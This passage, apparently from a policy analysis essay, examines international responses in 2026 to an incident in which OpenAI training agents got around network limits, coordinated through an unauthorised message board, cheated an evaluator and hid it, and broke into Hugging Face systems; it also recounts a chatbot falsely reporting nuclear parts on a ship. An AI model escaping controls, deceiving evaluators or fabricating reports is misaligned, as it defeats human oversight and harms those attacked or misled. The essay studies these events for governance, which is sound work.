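Before the incident, on 25 June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department rejected a global framework, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and offered "innovation sovereignty" as the alternative, according to IANS. He meant a country's ability to contribute to the next breakthroughs. An American statement from September that repeats this position therefore can't count as a lesson from the incident.

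### The break-in at Hugging Face

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the events in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around limits on their network access, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

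Both companies disclosed what had happened, and METR investigated independently and reported in August. The agents reached only parts of the two companies' systems before people stopped them.

Outsiders got three accounts of the same event partly by luck. Hugging Face was the victim and had no reason to protect OpenAI's reputation. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, outsiders would have depended mostly on what OpenAI chose to publish. The law might not have helped much either. California's rule on AI systems that deceive their developers makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception. These agents were in a test of hacking skills, so lawyers could have argued about whether OpenAI had to report anything.

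### The panel's brief of 21 September

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief about two months after the attack, as world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) set out the panel's main findings. In it, Bengio said researchers had long expected people to lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), was capable enough to act on that goal, and had nothing around it to stop it. He said all three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

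The panel's immediate lesson was that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and that safeguards are not improving as fast as capabilities. It also drew a graver lesson about training. It thinks that agents trained with current methods can develop their own goals, break safety rules they have understood, and hide what they are doing. If so, better network security would help less than one might hope, because more capable agents could understand the safeguards and plan around them.

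The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it did not treat that uncertainty as reassuring. It said that stopping these agents does not prove that people will keep control of more capable ones. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that officials need this warning, because people tend to take a harmless near miss as a sign of safety.

Because the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, it described what aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity do and left the choice to governments. It also found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. This is probably its most useful finding for an international body, because it supports shared reporting whatever caused this break-in.

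The panel worked quickly for a UN body, partly because it published an advance, unedited version and the UN does not review or approve its findings. It also had better sources than the experts who explained Chernobyl in 1986. Those experts depended on the Soviet government, while the panel had accounts from the developer, the victim and an outside investigator.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

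Two days later, France used its month as president of the Security Council to hold a meeting on frontier AI, which its foreign minister chaired. The Council had discussed AI before, but the Center on International Cooperation calls this the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain biological, chemical and cyber expertise that people can misuse.

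Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what the four invited speakers wanted, and *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* gives his proposals in full.

| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel | Licences and compulsory liability insurance for frontier AI, proof to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to release, a common definition of incidents and shared reporting |
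| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting and classification of incidents, secure channels for warning governments and infrastructure operators |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways to verify commitments, common safety tests and notification of serious incidents |
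| Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face | Stronger global standards for disclosing incidents, compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did, more open-source AI |

Altman, Amodei, Delangue and Bengio all asked for some form of incident reporting, including the head of the company whose agents had escaped and the head of the company they had attacked. Governments seldom get this much agreement from the people they would regulate. The requests also suited the speakers, since Delangue's business depends on open models and common standards would bind Altman's and Amodei's competitors as well as their own companies. Only Bengio asked for licences, which would let a government stop a company from building a system.

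The governments agreed much less. The French foreign minister said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control them, and urged states to write rules together within the UN, according to Xinhua. Britain's foreign secretary wanted more openness from companies and better preparation for accidents. The United States, China and Russia restated their positions on who should decide. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) described Washington and Beijing as still divided over whether AI needs global guardrails. The meeting was a briefing, so members made statements and did not vote on a text.

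The Center on International Cooperation recounts that, on the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed at a press conference in New York that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. He announced this cross-border incident while the Council, elsewhere in the city, was hearing requests for a reporting system.

### The agreement between Washington and Beijing

The only new arrangement that week came from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington. Late on 25 September, the White House published a list of outcomes that included a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the list did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side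 would tell the other.

The two governments used different terms for the subject. According to the White House, they had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported. According to Wu, the Chinese statement the next day referred to artificial intelligence. The difference may be harmless, but a channel for superintelligence might carry only warnings about the most advanced systems, while one for AI could also cover an ordinary chatbot that misleads an army.

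A false report from an ordinary chatbot may have helped bring about the channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report of 18 September about an episode that spring, during the war between the United States and Iran. An intelligence analyst in American special operations used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot's report falsely stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship. A senior analyst then reread the report and saw that it was baseless, and the military called off the operation. CNN had four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter.

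Two days after CNN's report, negotiators spent eight hours in New York on trade and AI. The Huxiu writer thinks the near miss at sea directly caused the creation of the channel, though he concedes that neither government has connected the two. The dates fit, but two days is very little time to create a new item for a summit. The summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, which fits the ship incident better. The US Treasury led the AI channel, and it would be an odd choice for preventing a mistaken boarding at sea.

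Trade may also have helped. The teams discussed AI during consultations on economic issues, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. According to Huxiu, the American trade representative kept export controls on chips off the agenda. A channel required little of either government and gave their leaders something to announce. The Hugging Face break-in, the ship and the wish for a successful summit could all have contributed, but how much each mattered is unknown.

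### What followed by December

The negotiators postponed the hard questions until the November talks. Huxiu reported that the two sides disagreed about who would decide whether an incident was a serious threat to national security, and that China objected to a threshold set by one side alone. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the two countries first define a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information, and on what should happen if one of them failed to report. The commentary attributed the lack of detail in September to a shortage of time.

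Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, set out the American aims on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

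Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and that Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without defining it. The guardrails may be the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described afterwards. That understanding would be useful, but it does not specify when either country should warn the other about an escaped agent.

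It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) was still proposing topics for it in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, above all what developers must do before they release a system. According to a caption in the article, the dialogue was due that month. It is also unclear whether the two governments have privately agreed on alert thresholds. The 1963 hotline agreement specified the cable route and the equipment, and the line was working ten weeks later. By contrast, nearly eight weeks after the AI channel was announced, the public did not know who would answer it.

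The channel also depends on a relationship that could quickly turn bad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' view that new American limits on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington will test the relationship. A hotline is most valuable when relations are poor, which is also when governments often suspend talks. Clear thresholds would help, because an official who has a duty to send a warning doesn't need to decide whether it is a good time politically to contact Beijing.

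The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, raised the matter again at the Security Council on 24 November, in a debate on resolving conflicts. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He also wanted AI companies held to account, as governments already do with the makers of aircraft and medicines. By then, two months after the first meeting, governments had put none of these measures in place.

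### A misaligned system or a careless company?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) do not dispute that the break-in happened, but in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* they argue that the UN panel drew the wrong lesson from it by treating a company's misconduct as a technical mystery. In their view, the system did "exactly what it was built to do", because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, left them without legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its norms weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route.

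They object to the choice of case for the same reason. They argue that the panel, by starting with agents, presented a familiar failure of secure design and oversight as a new class of risk. The panel had many other cases to choose from. Huxiu cites a count by CLTR, a British organisation, of 1,664 incidents of AI systems out of control by August, 306 of them in July. The definition behind such a count must be very broad. Even so, one striking case is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way, and nobody has shown that the Hugging Face break-in was typical.

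The critics also object to the panel's language. They quote passages in which agents recognise a safety conflict, or willingly accept a "sacrifice" for the benefit of the group. They regard the agents' written reasoning as plausible text produced from training data and context, not as evidence of intentions. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a related complaint about the preliminary report in July. The OECD's 2019 definition of AI systems refers to "human-defined objectives", but the UN panel's definition doesn't mention humans. Salvaggio fears that rules based on the panel's definition will overlook the people who build the systems. Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked, also warned the Security Council against describing AI in human terms.

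Tucker and colleagues would rely on liability. They argue that a company that builds and runs a dangerous system should pay for the damage, and that this is reason enough to act without settling a disputed question about human extinction. They also criticise the panel for being opaque.

The panel had anticipated some of this. Its brief explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from deliberate corporate choices about training, testing and access. The panel also discussed liability, but saw difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one company. Its public summary put poor security first. Speaking in the Security Council two weeks before the critics published their article, Bengio called for compulsory liability insurance. He also told people who suspected a marketing stunt that many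 independent experts had validated the behaviour.

The panel looks beyond poor security as an explanation mainly because researchers had already seen models cheat in tests and hide it, including models from companies other than OpenAI. Its explanation involves reward hacking, in which training rewards a system for a high score and the system finds a way to get the score without doing the task. This is close to the critics' account of a fixed goal and harmful shortcuts. The panel and the critics disagree less about the mechanism than about whether to call it misalignment or negligence, and it can be both.

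The choice of word still affects which rules people will want. If weak security and supervision explain the break-in, strict liability and a standard for isolating tests should prevent most similar break-ins. Those measures would only delay the problem if training produces agents that conceal their actions, and governments would eventually need rules about training methods. Liability also works badly when the harm is too large for the responsible company to pay for.

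To help separate the two explanations, several developers could run similar agents in well-isolated tests that always offer an honest way to succeed, and let outsiders examine the results. This would support the critics if the cheating and concealment largely disappeared, and the panel if they persisted. Until someone does this, it seems sensible to treat the poor security as established and the broader claim about training as well supported but unsettled. The critics are right that a panel advising every government should say plainly who built, trained and supervised the system.

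### The test applied to each body

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. This count doesn't show what governments believed about AI or whether they adopted any rules. A president who mentions AI might want to restrain it, buy it or share in the profits. Most of the rise may have nothing to do with the Hugging Face incident, since far more people used AI in 2026 than in 2022.

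| Body | Did shared beliefs change? | Did rules or practices change? | Did evidence cause the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Yes, among its experts | It makes no rules | Yes, though part of the change came before the incident was public |
| General Assembly | No agreed finding | No | Nothing to explain except the attention |
| Security Council | No, members stayed divided | No, apart from a new subject for discussion | The incident probably influenced the meeting |
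| Global Dialogue | No consensus in July | No | It has not met since the incident became public |
| United States and China | Partly | An announced channel without public thresholds | Possibly, along with the ship incident and trade |

The panel comes closest to learning. In May its co-chair doubted that colleagues would agree to include loss of control in the report, and in September the panel made it the subject of its first brief. The incident clearly caused the brief, but the panel had already changed between May and July, and that earlier change looks like gradual learning. Neither is yet a change in the UN as an institution, because UN members have not endorsed the panel's findings.

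The agreement between the United States and China is harder to judge because it is still mostly a promise. Both governments now share a modest belief that each should be able to alert the other to a serious AI incident. A working channel for those alerts would be a new practice. If officials use it and their successors keep it, it will count as simple learning, like the hotline.

The two governments seem further apart on how dangerous AI is. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, called this the strongest language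 on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. EconoTimes reported that Xi also urged both countries that month to address AI security risks and keep the technology under human control.

The essay is good evidence that people near the top of the Party take loss of control seriously, but weaker evidence that they would restrain their own developers. A realist would point out that the warnings may be meant to support China's case for international rules that would constrain American companies. But *Qiushi* is written chiefly for Party officials, and such strong language to a domestic audience was hardly needed for diplomacy.

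American leaders have changed their views less. Trump dismissed the AI companies' warnings, and when he agreed to the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent has sounded more worried, saying in his November speech that the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced. This could be the start of a change in belief, or just a negotiating position before a summit.

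### What to look for by May 2027

The Global Dialogue next meets in May 2027, with a new report from the panel. That is about eight months after the September meetings, longer than governments took to agree on the nuclear notification treaty after Chernobyl. By then, there should be some evidence of whether governments have learned.

Readers can most easily check whether Washington and Beijing have published the terms of their channel. A list of the kinds of incidents they will report, a deadline and the names of the two offices responsible would be enough to show that the channel is more than an announcement. A joint exercise would be stronger evidence. If the two governments have not met for the dialogue by May, or if one has suspended it over chips or tariffs, the September agreement probably owed more to the summit than to the incident.

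Another sign would be a common definition of an AI incident that covers near misses. All four speakers at the Security Council wanted better incident reporting, so a government that blocks a definition would have to explain why. A statement from the Dialogue welcoming the panel's work would mean little, because UN meetings routinely issue them. It would mean more if governments endorsed a specific finding, such as that halting the 2026 agents does not assure control over later ones, and agreed to report incidents because of it.

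The panel has promised to post updated versions of its brief and list the earlier ones, so readers can see whether it changes its mind as evidence arrives. INSAG took six years to revise its account of Chernobyl. In its 2027 report, the panel should include cases it did not select for their drama and answer the argument about corporate responsibility. If the press had already covered every incident in the report, the panel would still be depending on journalists and on whatever companies chose to disclose.

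The main things to watch are whether officials in Washington ask for measures that would burden American companies, such as compulsory reporting or outside checks on how they isolate their tests, and whether the language in *Qiushi* leads to limits on Chinese developers. Either change would be more convincing if it came while the other government still refused to make one.

There will almost certainly be more incidents before May. When an AI agent next causes an incident in another country, reporters can ask when the affected government found out, and from whom. In September 2026, the Australian public heard about one from its prime minister at a press conference. If the government where the developer is based tells officials in the next affected country within a day, that would suggest governments have learned from earlier incidents. Successful warnings might stay secret, so the two governments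 should at least publish how many they exchange each year.
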